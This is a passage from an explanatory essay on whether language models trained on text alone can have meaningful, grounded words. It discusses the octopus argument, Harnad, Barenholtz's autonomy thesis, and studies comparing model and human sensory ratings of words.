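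For 30 strongly pleasant or unpleasant words, the program started with one bit of uncertainty per word, the same as for a coin toss. Giving it the ratings of two words reduced the average to 0.67 bits; without the patterns in text, the average would have fallen only to about 0.93. The effect was much weaker across 12,787 ordinary words, where the patterns helped most once the program had ratings for about 15% of them. Because Louwerse's "grounding" consisted of giving the program people's ratings, the experiment shows how information spreads through a vocabulary once it has a source, but not that the source has to be perception.

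### The octopus argument

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, two computational linguists, brought the problem to language models in 2020. They defined meaning as a relation between expressions and communicative intentions, which are what speakers want to get across by using the expressions. In symbols, meaning is a set of pairs

M ⊆ E × I

where E is the set of expressions and I the set of intentions that speakers can use them to convey. The intentions are about something outside language. Someone who says "It's cold in here" may want a hearer to close a particular window. The sentence also has a conventional meaning, which stays the same across occasions, and the hearer combines it with knowledge of the speaker and the room to work out the intention.

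A text-only model's training data contain expressions but no intentions. To discover which expressions go with which intentions, a learner needs some access to both. Bender and Koller therefore concluded that "a system trained only on form has a priori no way to learn meaning".

Bender and Koller illustrated this with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and exchange messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the things A and B write about, but it learns which signals tend to follow which. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place. Bender and Koller predicted that A would eventually notice the switch. If A sent instructions for a coconut catapult and asked for comments, or wrote that an angry bear was chasing her and she had only a couple of sticks, the octopus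 would have no useful reply.

They also tested GPT-2, a text-only model from 2019, which gave incoherent advice about the bear and failed at simple arithmetic. They argued that no model trained purely on text could do such arithmetic, a prediction that failed almost immediately. Julian Michael's 2020 post *To Dissect an Octopus* reports that the blogger Gwern Branwen gave similar prompts to GPT-3, a larger text-only model, which got the sums right and, after some prompt adjustments, gave reasonable-sounding advice about the bear. Coelho Mollo and Millière add that later models often give plausible answers about coconut catapults too.

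The octopus had overheard only two people, whereas GPT-3 had read a large part of the web, including advice about bears. An octopus with so little text might still fail, but more text would fix the problem. Bender and Koller were trying to show that no amount of text would be enough.

Michael thinks tests like these miss the point, because the scenarios were meant to illustrate what the octopus lacks, not to test for it. Bender and Koller officially claimed that a system trained only on form would fail "a sufficiently sensitive test". No number of passed tests can refute this claim, so it also predicts very little. Michael also observes that GPT-2's failures were weak evidence, since predicting text is a different task from telling the truth. When Allyson Ettinger gave BERT, another text-trained model, the sentence "A robin is not a" to complete, its top prediction was "robin". That may show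 that BERT doesn't understand "not", or only that nobody had found a way to get it to produce true sentences.

Without the predictions, only the claim about data remains. Coelho Mollo and Millière tell the story so that A never notices the switch, and the octopus's messages still seem to mean nothing to the octopus. This version is closer to the argument of Searle, who also assumes perfect performance. But Searle's argument applies to any program, however it came about, while Bender and Koller object only to learning from form. They could accept that a system learned meanings if its training included the situations that people were talking about.

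The surviving argument depends heavily on the definition of meaning. A critic who thinks meaning consists in relations among words will say that the octopus has learned it, and nothing in the story gives that critic a reason to think otherwise. Nor does it follow from the absence of intentions in the data that a learner cannot find out about them. People wrote the text because they had intentions, and a clever enough reader might infer some of them, as a detective learns about a burglary without having seen it. How much a model can infer this way is an empirical question.

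### Five kinds of grounding

Harnad's symbols need a connection to the senses, while Bender and Koller's expressions need a connection to intentions, and both go by the name of grounding. Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five uses of the term:

- Referential grounding connects a word or internal state to the thing it is about, such as "Paris" to the city.
- Sensorimotor grounding connects a word to representations of perception and action. For "football" these might include the look of a pitch and the movement of kicking.
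- Relational grounding connects words to other words, such as "bachelor" to "unmarried" and "male".
- Communicative grounding is what two speakers achieve when they make sure they understand each other, for instance by asking for a garbled remark again.
- Epistemic grounding connects words to stored information. MYCIN, a medical program from the 1970s, searched a collection of rules about blood infections when a user entered symptoms.

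Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that only referential grounding can solve Harnad's problem. Connecting the word "football" to a stored image of a pitch links one representation to another, but doesn't explain what makes the image an image of a pitch. Resemblance might explain it, but then the grounding would come from resemblance rather than from the link between word and image. Relational, communicative and epistemic grounding face the same difficulty, since the content of words, speakers' thoughts and databases also needs explaining. They make a partial exception for logical words like "and", whose meaning may consist entirely in their inferential role.

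This is a good objection to the view that adding pictures to a model automatically gives its words reference. It is less damaging to Harnad, who asks for more than stored images. His learner acts on actual apples and corrects its mistakes, so its words are connected to the apples themselves. But the objection means the theory should emphasise contact with the world and correction. If these secure reference, it is no longer obvious that the contact must come through eyes and hands. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue on this basis that even a text-only model's internal states can refer.

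In the Twin Earth case, a detector for the visible features of water would also respond to XYZ, so an ability to recognise things cannot by itself explain why Oscar's word applies only to H2O. Harnad could reply that he never set out to explain this. In *Afterthoughts on grounding prompted by DeepSeek*, a later dialogue with another model, he says that he is doing cognitive science and asking what thinkers can do, and that all categories outside logic and mathematics are approximate. On that reading, his theory describes what someone needs to use a word competently, and something else, perhaps Putnam's community of experts, must settle exactly what the word refers to.

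### Borrowed grounding

Harnad grants that ChatGPT's abilities surprised him and everyone else, but he denies that it understands. He compares it to a dictionary. Its words depend on the experience of the people who wrote its training text, just as a dictionary's depend on the experience of its compilers, and he calls both "parasitic". A reader who has grounded enough vocabulary can learn a new word from either. Harnad argues that the model cannot, even if it can recite many definitions, because indirect grounding has to start from some direct grounding, and the model therefore has neither.

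The comparison with a dictionary explains how a system that has never met an apple can teach someone about apples. It explains less well why the system can answer questions that nobody has asked before, which no dictionary can do. Harnad suggests, as a hunch, that language on a very large scale contains regularities that help the model. He makes a separate claim that understanding feels like something and that models lack this feeling, though he admits he cannot explain why a fully grounded robot would need it.

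*Will multimodal large language models ever achieve deep understanding of the world?* (2025) treats text-only models as completely ungrounded and assumes that models that also take other kinds of input, such as images, have so far gained only a shallow understanding. Harnad's standard, T3, is higher still, since it requires a robot that can match people in everything they do with the things they talk about.

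Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, give the idea of borrowing a mathematical form. They begin with a person in some state of knowledge h who wants to find something out. The person can consult texts and interpret them. P_human(h) is the set of propositions that an ideally careful reader could draw from reliable texts in this way. Or the person can prompt a model and interpret its output, which yields another set, P_AI(h). The model's answer is sound if

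P_AI(h) ⊆ P_human(h)

that is, if it contains nothing that the careful reader could not have found. Anything extra is a hallucination, which is not the same as a falsehood. A model that repeats an error from the reliable texts is not hallucinating, whereas a lucky guess that no text supports is a hallucination even though it is true. Ambiguous prompts make soundness harder. If a saver and a swimmer both type "Is the bank safe?", an answer that is sound for both can include only propositions that belong to both their sets.

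In this framework, people also have a direct link to the world through experience, and the model does not. Floridi and colleagues conclude that models circumvent the symbol grounding problem rather than solve it, because they use content that humans have already grounded. They also regard hallucination as intrinsic to how models work.

Floridi and colleagues state this position mathematically but do not prove it. They set up the comparison so that a model's output gets its propositions from a human interpreter, and someone who thinks that a model's states refer in their own right would draw the diagram differently. Their definition of hallucination also does not show that models must hallucinate. The framework is more useful for showing where borrowing should succeed and where it should fail. A model can be right about apples where people who knew about them wrote down enough of what they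 knew, but where they did not, it has no experience of its own to check its answers against.

People also borrow from other people's writing, as Luke did when he read one sentence about Peano and sent his text message. He had no experience of Peano, but unlike a text-only model, he had experience of other things, such as people, books and numbers of apples. Harnad considers this difference decisive because Luke's experience allowed him to understand the words in the sentence. A causal-historical theorist would instead ask whether Luke meant to use the name for the same man as the writer did.

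## The argument from competence without senses

Harnad and the causal-historical theorists disagree about which connection to the world gives Luke's words their meaning, but both assume there is one. Elan Barenholtz, a cognitive scientist at Florida Atlantic University, argues that language works without any such connection and that language models have shown this. He defended this view in *Language Is an Autonomous Organism, Not a Tool*, a 2025 episode of the podcast Theories of Everything, and again in an essay in May 2026.

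### Tablets that predict themselves

*LLMs show language does not describe reality* (Barenholtz, 2026) begins with imaginary clay tablets from a lost civilisation. Nobody can translate them, because there are no bilingual texts and no known descendants. Then someone finds an algorithm that works out the symbols on the right side of each tablet from those on the left. This would be a remarkable discovery, but people would still want to know what the symbols mean. Barenholtz then replaces the tablets with the internet, the algorithm with a language model, and the lost civilisation with our own, so that the same question arises about our words.

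Barenholtz's example is "red". A text-only model has never seen the colour, but it has learned where the word tends to occur in relation to "orange", "blood", "firetruck", "angry" and "stop". The word's vector is its address among the other words, and Barenholtz insists there is "no content at the address". A model can still learn to talk using only such addresses.

Barenholtz calls the property that makes this possible autogeneration, meaning that a body of text contains enough structure to show how it should continue. The abstract of Barenholtz's talk *Nature's Memory* distinguishes this property of the text from autoregression, the process by which a model writes token by token. Barenholtz adds that the structure has to be long-range. A program that looks only at the last two words of "The keys to the old, wooden kitchen cabinet" will probably continue with "is", although the plural "keys"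 requires "are". A language model also looks at a limited number of earlier tokens, but the limit is now so high that it rarely matters.

In Thoughtforms Life's *Discussion #1 with Elan Barenholtz*, a conversation with the biologist Michael Levin, Barenholtz compares the models to jello, which takes the shape of its mould. On this view, the models took on a structure already in the text rather than inventing a way of talking. As evidence, he mentions simple experiments in which models failed to learn sequences like the Fibonacci numbers, where each number is the sum of the previous two. He thinks they failed because the rule is external to the data. But anyone with two neighbouring numbers can derive all the later ones, much as the algorithm derives one side of a tablet from the other. The sequence instead lacks recurring patterns of tokens. The experiments suggest that models need such patterns,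 but do not show how those patterns got into language.

Barenholtz told Levin that "red" does not pick out a colour in the way philosophers have supposed. He thinks language doesn't need reference and also can't have it, because if each word comes from the pattern of earlier words, no other mechanism can be generating it. He accepts that the world affects what people say, but he thinks perception acts like a prompt. When he sees Levin and says "there's Michael Levin", visual information enters his language system, as a picture can enter a model that also takes images, and language then continues by its own logic.

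He calls it "the obvious conclusion" that language works this way in people too, but admits that the claim is controversial. *How Do I Know What to Say Next?* (Bishop and Cowley, 2026) quotes a more cautious version from the essay, in which the brain is not "literally an LLM" but may use the same predictive structure to produce words.

### Structuralism and the distributional hypothesis

The idea that a language is a system of relations is more than a century old. The Swiss linguist Ferdinand de Saussure pointed out that French "mouton" covers both the animal and its meat, whereas English "sheep" covers only the animal because English also has "mutton". A word's contribution therefore depends partly on which other words the language has. Saussure's structuralist followers treated language as a system of signs whose value comes from their differences from one another.

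In 1954 the American linguist Zellig Harris turned part of this idea into a method. The distributional hypothesis, which developed from his work, holds that words with similar meanings occur in similar contexts. "Apple" and "pear" can both fill the gap in "The ___ bruised when it fell", but "Tuesday" can't. Alvarado (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know*, quotes Harris's claim that a distributional description of a language is complete "without intrusion of other features such as history or meaning". J. R. Firth's line about the company a word keeps is now the usual slogan for the hypothesis. But Brunila and LaViolette, in *What company do words keep?*, find that Firth's theory was quite different from Harris's, because Firth extended a word's company beyond language while Harris considered only linguistic forms.

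The hypothesis also has a weak and a strong reading. On the weak reading, a word's distribution is evidence about its meaning. A referential theorist can accept this, since people use words for similar things in similar sentences. On the strong reading, the distribution is the meaning, and Barenholtz needs something close to this.

Language models have revived interest in these ideas. Crooked Timber's *Cultural theory was right about the death of the author* (2025), discussing a book by Weatherby, describes the models as a working example of structuralist theory. Alvarado considers them the first real test of a theory of meaning without reference, and finds the results mixed. The models write well but also produce fluent falsehoods, which he takes as a reason to return to reference. He even says that their true sentences are true by accident. This is hard to believe when the models answer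 so many factual questions correctly, and he himself notes that their errors were becoming less frequent. He and Barenholtz describe how the models work in much the same way but draw opposite conclusions about reference.

### The argument in six steps

Barenholtz presents his view informally. It can be set out as follows:

1. A text-only model can be linguistically competent.
2. A text-only model has no access to the things that its words are supposed to refer to.
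3. So relations among tokens explain its competence, and reference does not.
4. The same relations explain the competence of human speakers.
5. Whatever does no work in explaining linguistic competence is no part of meaning.
6. So reference is no part of the meaning of words.

Premise 5 is an addition, which supplies the missing link between what users of words can do and what the words mean.

Barenholtz's texts support three different conclusions, and each needs more of the argument than the one before:

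- Perception is unnecessary for linguistic competence. This needs only premises 1 and 2.
- Reference plays no part in the mechanism that produces language. This needs premise 3 for models and premise 4 for people.
- Words do not refer. This needs premise 5 as well.

Putnam could accept that perception is unnecessary, and probably the claim about the mechanism too. His concepts of elms and beeches were the same, so when he said "elm", it was not because he could tell which trees the word stood for. Only the claim that words do not refer contradicts him. Even the sixth step does not quite establish that claim, because a word might have a referent that is no part of its meaning, just as Dartmouth's location is no part of the meaning of its name. Barenholtz would presumably reply that reference then has nothing left to explain.

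### Which models count

Premise 1 is easy to defend for language models in general. In late 2026 the best of them hold long conversations, write working software and solve problems that had defeated specialists. A more ordinary skill, keeping a thread of related meanings running through a text, is closer to what the premise requires. Such a thread is called an isotopy. The words about food in a story about a dinner party are an example. *Large Language Models Preserve Semantic Isotopies* (2025) reports that five models maintained isotopies when they continued stories from 10,000 prompts.

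But the most impressive systems learn from more than text. The leading chatbots also take images, and developers train them to use tools like web search and to solve problems with automatically checked answers. When a model's code fails a test, the model gets a narrow kind of contact with something other than human writing. Even DeepSeek's R1, a text-only model from January 2025, gained much of its skill at mathematics from checked answers. Barenholtz's argument requires a system that has learned from text alone, such as GPT-3 after pre-training in 2020. Such models are fluent and can state a great many facts, which is enough for premise 1 if competence means using language sensibly in conversation. But the achievements of the newest systems don't show how competent a model could become from text alone.

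Premise 2 is true if "access" means perception, since a text-only model has never seen an apple. But premise 3 follows only if "access" means any connection to apples at all, and whether the model lacks that is disputed. Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether the vectors in a text-only model are ever about "dogs, uranium, elections, or rainstorms", and anyone who thinks they might be will say that premise 2 switches between these two senses of "access". Barenholtz could answer that he is describing the computation, which takes tokens and returns tokens whatever their history. That describes the input and output fairly, but it doesn't explain why the tokens are related as they are.

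### Why "apples" predicts "trees"

A falling barometer often precedes a storm because low air pressure causes both. Someone who had never heard of air pressure could make decent forecasts from the barometer alone, but those forecasts would still come true because of air pressure.

The relations among tokens seem to be like this. In English text, "apples" predicts "trees" because apples grow on trees and people have written about it. If apples grew underground like potatoes, people would have written about digging them up, and a model trained on that text would have learned different relations and finished "Apples grow" differently. This is the common-cause objection to premise 3. Phillip Hart, a reader, made a similar point in a comment beneath Barenholtz's essay. He wrote that the structures of language "didn't create themselves". People created them, he said, and children re-create them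 by first noticing which things their carers use words for.

A little probability theory helps to separate what is right in premise 3 from what is wrong. Let W be the way the world is, T the training text and M the trained model. Leaving aside what the developers know and build in, the world can affect the model only through the text:

W → T → M

So once the text is given, the world makes no further difference to the model:

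P(M | T, W) = P(M | T)

This is the sense in which Barenholtz is right that the model needs only text. But the equation does not make M independent of W. If I(X; Y) measures how much knowing X reduces one's uncertainty about Y, then

I(W; M) ≤ I(W; T)

The model can contain no more information about the world than its training text does, though the text may contain a great deal. Experiments are needed to determine how much of it a model extracts. The relations among tokens explain why the model writes "trees", but not why "trees" is the right answer.

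One of Barenholtz's possible replies is that text is predictable even when its words refer to nothing. A model will readily complete "A unicorn has a single" with "horn", even though unicorns don't exist. This shows that a pattern does not need a referent of its own. But people explain "unicorn" with words like "horse" and "horn", which they do use to refer to things, and it is hard to see how a whole language could have arisen if nobody had ever used a word to refer to anything.

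A better reply is that causes are not the same as referents. A drought leaves narrow rings in a tree, but the rings don't refer to the drought. The common-cause objection shows that the world shaped the text, but one could accept this and still deny that it did so through reference. Unlike tree rings, however, words can be used wrongly, and people correct one another when they call a pear an apple. These corrections help keep "apple" near words like "orchard" and "cider" in text, and they are difficult to describe without saying that "apple" applies to some fruits and not to others.

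Barenholtz told Levin that he does not yet understand where the structure of language came from, and he conjectures that brains could already learn how sequences of perceptions and actions continue. That might explain how people can learn a language. It doesn't explain why "apples" often appears near "trees" in English text, unless those perceptions include seeing apples on trees, in which case actual apples are part of the explanation.

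Premise 3 also relies on a quick inference from how a model learned to how it works. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* calls this kind of inference a confusion of levels. Evolution shaped the human brain for survival and reproduction, but that does not mean a person doing long division is really doing something about reproduction. Similarly, training rewards a network only for predicting tokens, which does not by itself show how the network predicts them. It may have developed internal states that keep track of apples. The training objective therefore cannot establish Barenholtz's claim that a model has no need of a representation of the world.

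### From models to people

A schoolchild and a pocket calculator can both multiply 17 by 24, but the child uses times tables and carries digits, while the calculator works in binary. The calculator shows that binary arithmetic is sufficient for multiplication, but not that the child uses it. Premise 4 needs a reason to think that people and models are more alike than the child and the calculator are.

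Barenholtz argues, in replies to readers of his newsletter, that language models show that text contains the structure needed to generate more text. If people produced language by some other means, such as grammatical rules or grounding, he thinks it would be "extremely surprising" for the text to contain this structure. The argument is weakened by another possible explanation, which is that orderly activities generally leave orderly records. A program could learn from a large archive of chess games to predict the next move fairly well, and the archive would have its patterns because the players were trying to checkmate each other. The program's success would not be a reason to infer that the players had chosen their moves by predicting the next entry in the archive.

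Piantadosi makes a similar argument against a different theory. In *Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language*, he argues that the models' success undermines claims that much of grammar is innate, and that the models are genuine theories of language. Katzir, a linguist at Tel Aviv University, replied that it is surprising that anyone would take them for good theories of actual human linguistic cognition. His objection applies at least as much to Barenholtz. Piantadosi is disputing a claim about what a learner must be born with, and a learner that succeeds without it is direct evidence against that claim. Barenholtz is asking which of two sufficient mechanisms people use, so he needs evidence about people.

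He does offer some evidence. People produce and understand sentences piece by piece, and predictable words take them less effort. They also make errors like "The key to the cabinets are missing", where the verb agrees with a nearby plural instead of its subject, and he notes that such effects grow with distance. He adds that brain activity during language use resembles the internal vectors of models. All this fits the idea that people predict words, but it fits almost as well with a speaker describing a room they are looking at, since speech comes out one word at a time whatever it is about. So even if people use prediction, this evidence doesn't show that they use nothing else.

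People and language models may also predict words differently. According to an article in The India Forum (2026), human listeners first group words into structured units and then make predictions within those units, while language models predict continuously without such a stage. This contrast may be too sharp, since Piantadosi thinks that models do represent syntactic structure, even though nobody builds it in. But if the finding about listeners is right, similar output is weak evidence that people and models share a mechanism.

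Children's learning is a harder problem for premise 4. A reader of Barenholtz's newsletter quoted the psychologist Keith Holyoak, who points out that language models receive orders of magnitude more training data than any human being. Barenholtz has two answers. The first is that how a system acquired its abilities may not matter, because if next-token prediction "solves language", it would be unreasonable to suppose that people use a completely different mechanism. This is the argument from sufficiency again, and the calculator is still a counterexample. The second is that current training is crude, whereas children get a better curriculum, with information from several senses in a suitable setting. That is plausible, but if sights and actions are what allow a child to learn from so few words, then relations among words do not fully explain the child's competence.

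Barenholtz believes that children hear streams of words, predict what comes next and learn from being right or wrong. Another reader objected that a learner uses every available clue to try to work out what the other person means. Experiments by the psychologist Dare Baldwin in the early 1990s support this objection. Baldwin gave toddlers a new toy to play with while an adult looked at a different toy inside a bucket and said a new word. By about 18 months, toddlers took the word to name the toy that the adult was looking at. If they simply attached a word to whatever they were experiencing when they heard it, they would have attached it to the toy in their hands.

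The toddler learns from the adult's gaze which object the word is for, and most people would call this learning what the word refers to. Barenholtz could treat the gaze as one more input to a system that learns how things go together, and perhaps it is, but the toddler still learns the word's referent from it. A text-only model may reach a similar command of the word by another route, so its success is little evidence of how the child learns.

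### From competence to meaning

Reference could be absent from the best explanation of how speakers produce words and still be part of what the words mean. Premise 5 rules this out without argument. Coins are a similar case. A vending machine accepts a coin because of its size, weight and metal, and an engineer can explain everything the machine does without mentioning governments. The coin's value still depends on who issued it and what other people will accept.

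Referential theorists mostly did not set out to explain how people produce sentences. Davidson and Montague wanted to explain when sentences are true and why some follow from others. Barenholtz's example "there is a chair in the living room", which Bishop and Cowley discuss, shows the difference. The sentence has no single right continuation. Depending on the situation, a hearer might move the chair, note that it is there or ask why it matters. The likely continuations could be the same whether or not the chair is there, but if it is not, the sentence is false in all these situations, and a hearer who goes to sit in the chair will not find it.

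Barenholtz can say more than this suggests. In a comment beneath the essay, Bishop reports that for Barenholtz the meaning of a statement is its capacity to generate imagery and perceptual confirmation as well as further language. Someone who hears a statement about a chair in the room pictures the chair, looks, and checks whether what is there matches the picture. This gives Barenholtz something that works like truth, but it also brings back a relation between the sentence and the contents of the room. He can say that the relation is indirect and runs through perception, while the word itself doesn't refer to anything. But Frege, who believed in reference, also thought that the link between a word and a thing was indirect.

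The view then looks more like a theory of how words are connected to the world than a denial that they are. *Language Models and Meaning* sorts theories of meaning by whether they link words directly to objects and properties, to the world through social practice, or to thoughts that themselves refer. Barenholtz thinks the point of language is to coordinate action, which puts him close to the social practice theories. He told Levin that language lacks reference "in the way that people have traditionally thought about it", which is a much weaker claim than that words do not refer.

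Reference helps explain coordination. Suppose one person asks another to bring the red chair from the living room, and the other brings it. Each person's language system continues in its own way, but the request succeeds only if both systems lead to the same chair. A referential theorist can explain this simply: the phrase stands for that chair when either person uses it. Barenholtz would have to say that their shared language and separate perceptions produce matching behaviour, which may be true but leaves out what the behaviour has to match.

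The clay tablets raise the same difficulty. Suppose the archaeologists later learn from a bilingual text that the tablets record deliveries of grain, then dig up a storehouse and find that one tablet lists more grain than the building could have held. The algorithm that predicted one side of the tablets from the other would not have revealed the error, since a false record can follow the usual pattern as well as a true one. Bishop and Cowley do not defend reference, but they also use the tablets to show that predictive structure is different from meaning. They think the meaning lay in what the people of the lost civilisation were doing with the symbols, and that the algorithm describes only the traces those people left.

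Some philosophers accept that models are fluent and conclude that premise 5 has things backwards. *The outputs of LLMs are meaningless* defends the view that words mean something only if they come from the right kind of intentions, which models cannot plausibly have. It concludes that the models' words mean nothing, even though people can use them to acquire true beliefs. Barenholtz could reply that a kind of meaning that makes no difference to how anyone talks is not worth a theory. This reply has some force against a theory that relies on hidden intentions, but less against one based on truth, because truth makes a difference to anyone who acts on what they read.

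## What can be learned about the world from text alone

People write more about how apples look and taste than about how a hand grips one, so a model that learns only from text should learn more about some kinds of experience than others. Psychologists can check this because they have already asked thousands of people how strongly they associate particular words with each sense.

### Ratings of sight, smell and movement

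Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, compared word ratings from four 2023 models with human ratings from two earlier surveys. In one survey, 829 people rated words on scales that do not mention the senses, such as how pleasant or exciting a word is and how easy it is to picture what it stands for. In the other, 3,500 people rated how much they experience a thing through each of six senses (the sixth was sensations inside the body) and through movements of five parts of the body. The comparison covered 4,442 English words, and about 1,100 more on the non-sensory scales. The models received nearly the same instructions as the people, but they kept replying that they had no body, so the researchers asked how much "human beings" experience each thing.

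People don't fully agree on such ratings, so for each scale Xu and colleagues tested whether a model agreed with an individual person about as well as two people agree with each other. The table gives the number of scales on which they found no sign that the model did worse.

| Model | Training data | Non-sensory scales (of 7) | Senses (of 6) | Movement (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Text | 4 | 0 | 0 |
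| PaLM | Text | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | Text and images | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| Gemini | Text and images | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The text-only models did well on some of the non-sensory scales. GPT-3.5's ratings of how pleasant words are had a correlation of 0.90 with people's average ratings, where 1 would mean exactly the same order. But neither text-only model matched people's ratings for any sense or any kind of movement. Xu and colleagues suggest that people may write less about how they move than about what they see, or that knowledge of movement may depend more on having moved. If the first explanation is right, training on text that says enough about movement would improve the models' movement ratings.

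Results from GPT-4 and Gemini, which were also trained on images, suggest that images help. GPT-4 improved over GPT-3.5 most on the scales that are closely tied to sight in people's ratings, such as how easy a thing is to picture. How closely a scale is tied to sight accounted for about 70% of the variation in improvement across scales, and for 26% when Gemini was compared with PaLM. Xu and colleagues call the analysis a pilot because the companies disclose too little about training to isolate the effect of images.

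Two results from the same study are evidence against attributing most of GPT-4's improvement to images. GPT-4 also caught up with people on taste, even though images have no taste. The shortfall in agreement went from 2.79 standard deviations for GPT-3.5 to 0.05 for GPT-4. DeepSeek-V3, a later model that learned from text alone, did about as well as GPT-4. A better text-only model may therefore achieve most of the improvement without images.

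None of this settles what the models' words refer to. A person born without a sense of smell can talk about flowers even if they have a poor idea of how strongly flowers smell to others. Accurate ratings would not show that a model's word "flower" refers to flowers either, since a skeptic can say that the model has learned how people write about smells.

### What simple word vectors contain

Commercial chatbots are awkward subjects for this research. Many have learned from images, and published ratings may have been in their training text. Chen, Parti and colleagues (2026), in *Chinese sensorimotor and embodiment norms for 3,000 lexicalized concepts*, avoided both problems by using word vectors of the older kind, with one fixed vector for each word. They collected new ratings of 3,000 Chinese words from 378 Mandarin speakers, on the same eleven scales of sense and movement. For 2,859 of the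 words they could find a vector in a collection computed from Chinese web pages and news. They then fitted a formula for each scale:

predicted rating = w · v + b

Here v is the word's vector, w is a list of weights, one for each number in v, and b is a constant. Chen and colleagues chose the weights using nine tenths of the words and predicted the ratings of the other tenth. They repeated this until they had predicted every word's rating without using that rating to choose the weights.

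The predictions had an average correlation of 0.62 with people's ratings, ranging from 0.39 for taste to 0.78 for sight. The formula predicted a taste rating of 3.0 out of 5 for "breakfast", while people gave it 4.5. For a word meaning "longing", it predicted a rating of 3.6 for sensations inside the body, while people gave it 4.2.

The figure for taste is low partly because more than 80% of the words had taste ratings below 1, which left little variation to predict. *Words that make SENSE* (Gupta, Mintz and Thomason, 2026), which covers about 34,000 English words and phrases, instead takes its results as a sign that text captures taste and smell well. Predicting from word vectors cut the average squared error from 0.028 to about 0.016, and the errors were smallest for those two senses. But when most words score close to zero, a formula can achieve a small error by predicting a low number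 for nearly all of them. Ranking the words correctly is harder, and by that test taste is the sense that text conveys least well.

The result for sight is surprising given how poorly some chatbots do. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o-mini, a small model that can take images as well as text. Its sight ratings for 1,572 English words had a correlation of −0.08 with people's, no better than guessing. When they trained it further on people's ratings of English words, the correlation rose above 0.8 on seven of the eleven scales.

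Training on Dutch ratings helped with English words too. One measure of how closely the model and people agree on which words are alike, across all the scales, rose from 0.19 to 0.58 after Dutch training and to 0.72 after English training. The Dutch ratings covered only the senses, yet the model also improved on movement. Training in a question-and-answer format helped much less and brought no improvement on five of the eleven scales.

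A model cannot learn how to rate an English word solely from a Dutch rating of how something else smells. It must already have had information that connects the two words, and the extra training presumably taught it to use this information to give ratings. If so, a model's poor ratings are weak evidence that it lacks the information, and even weaker evidence that the information is missing from text.

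In both studies, however, people who could see and taste supplied the ratings that the formula or the model learned from. Louwerse's program needed the same kind of help to tell pleasant words from unpleasant ones. Patterns of word use can place "breakfast", "soup" and "honey" together, but the formula needs some human ratings to identify that group as the one with strong tastes. A chatbot can often do without such help because it learns from the written testimony of people who can taste, in sentences like "honey tastes sweet".

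### Abstract words

Many words stand for nothing anyone can see or smell, so a text-only learner might be expected to do better with them. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) gave 21 models a task psychologists had earlier given to people. For each of 293 abstract nouns, each model listed four properties or situations it associated with the noun. The researchers sorted the answers into perception and movement, feelings and internal states, social matters, and associations with other words, then compared the proportions for each noun with those in people's answers.

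The best model reached an average correlation of 0.37, whereas two groups of people would reach about 0.97. In a second experiment, with 236 abstract words and different categories, the best models reached 0.33 and people 0.91. The models listed too many verbal associations and too few feelings, and larger models did no better. The models also resembled one another much more than they resembled people.

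The models did far better when asked for ratings directly. On 751 nouns and 14 scales, including colour, emotion and morality, the best model's ratings had an average correlation of 0.76 with people's, compared with an estimated human ceiling of 0.89. Larger models did do better on this task. Chlapanis and colleagues conclude that models have much of the relevant information but do not use it as people do when they answer freely.

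They also looked inside two models from Google's Gemma 3 family. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that approximates a model's internal vector as a sum of simpler parts:

v ≈ f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + … + f_n d_n

Each d is a fixed direction, called a feature, and each f is that feature's current strength. Only a few strengths are above zero at a time, which makes the features easier to interpret. For most of the scales, the researchers found a feature whose strength correlated with people's ratings at 0.6 to 0.8. When they fixed the feature for social content at a high strength, the model listed more social properties. Some features also responded to words outside their category.

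Several details make the gap harder to interpret. The human ceiling is based on comparisons between group averages, and one person's answers would match a group average less closely. The nouns in the first experiment came from a German study, and the models were given English translations. Translation is unlikely to explain so large a difference, especially since the second experiment gave a similar result. A bigger limitation for the question about text is that leading models in the study, such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, can also take images, as can the two Gemma models. The gap therefore cannot be attributed to learning from text alone, and training on images has evidently not closed it.

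Barsalou thinks a concept is partly made of the experiences that come to mind with it, so for him these differences are differences in the concepts themselves. A referential theorist can give them less weight. If one person hears "justice" and remembers being cheated, and another thinks of the word "fairness", they can still disagree about whether a particular verdict was just.

### Captions, colours and maps

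A more direct way to compare text with perception is to ask whether a language model and a vision model find the same things alike. Wang, Isola and Cheung (2025), in *Words That Make Language Models Perceive*, did this with Qwen3, a family of text-only models, and a vision model that had learned only from images. They took 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions. The vision model processed each picture, and Qwen3 processed each caption and continued it for 128 tokens. Wang and colleagues averaged Qwen3's internal vectors over the continuation, found the ten nearest neighbours of each caption and of each picture, and counted how many they shared:

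score = (1/n) Σ_i |T_i ∩ V_i| / k

T_i is the set of neighbours that the language model gives item i, and V_i is the set that the vision model gives it. Here k is 10 and n is 1,024, so two unrelated sets of neighbours would overlap by about 1%.

The score rose when the prompt asked Qwen3 to imagine seeing what the caption described. One caption was about Pattaya fried rice, a dish wrapped in an omelette. Without the instruction, Qwen3 wrote about where the dish comes from, and the caption's neighbours included a species of lizard and a cultural centre in South Korea. With the instruction, it described rice, egg and shrimp, and the neighbours included other plates of food. Asking Qwen3 to imagine hearing also raised the score when it was compared with a model trained on sounds. Larger versions of Qwen3 scored higher.

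Wang and colleagues tested whether any visual vocabulary would have the same effect. Removing the sensory words from Qwen3's continuations lowered the score, but so did adding ten random visual words to each caption, which showed that the details had to suit the scene. The instruction could also mislead Qwen3, which began to speculate about Dr. Seuss when given the caption of a map of Suess, a crater on Mars. The practical benefit was small. When a version of Qwen3 answered questions about pictures from captions alone, the instruction raised its score from 64.8 to 67.1.

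So a text-only model can infer enough from a short caption about how a thing probably looks to group it with things that look similar. But the score compares only patterns of similarity, and whether a matching pattern could make an internal state refer to anything is a further question. The researchers also had to know which caption belonged to which picture before they could compute the score.

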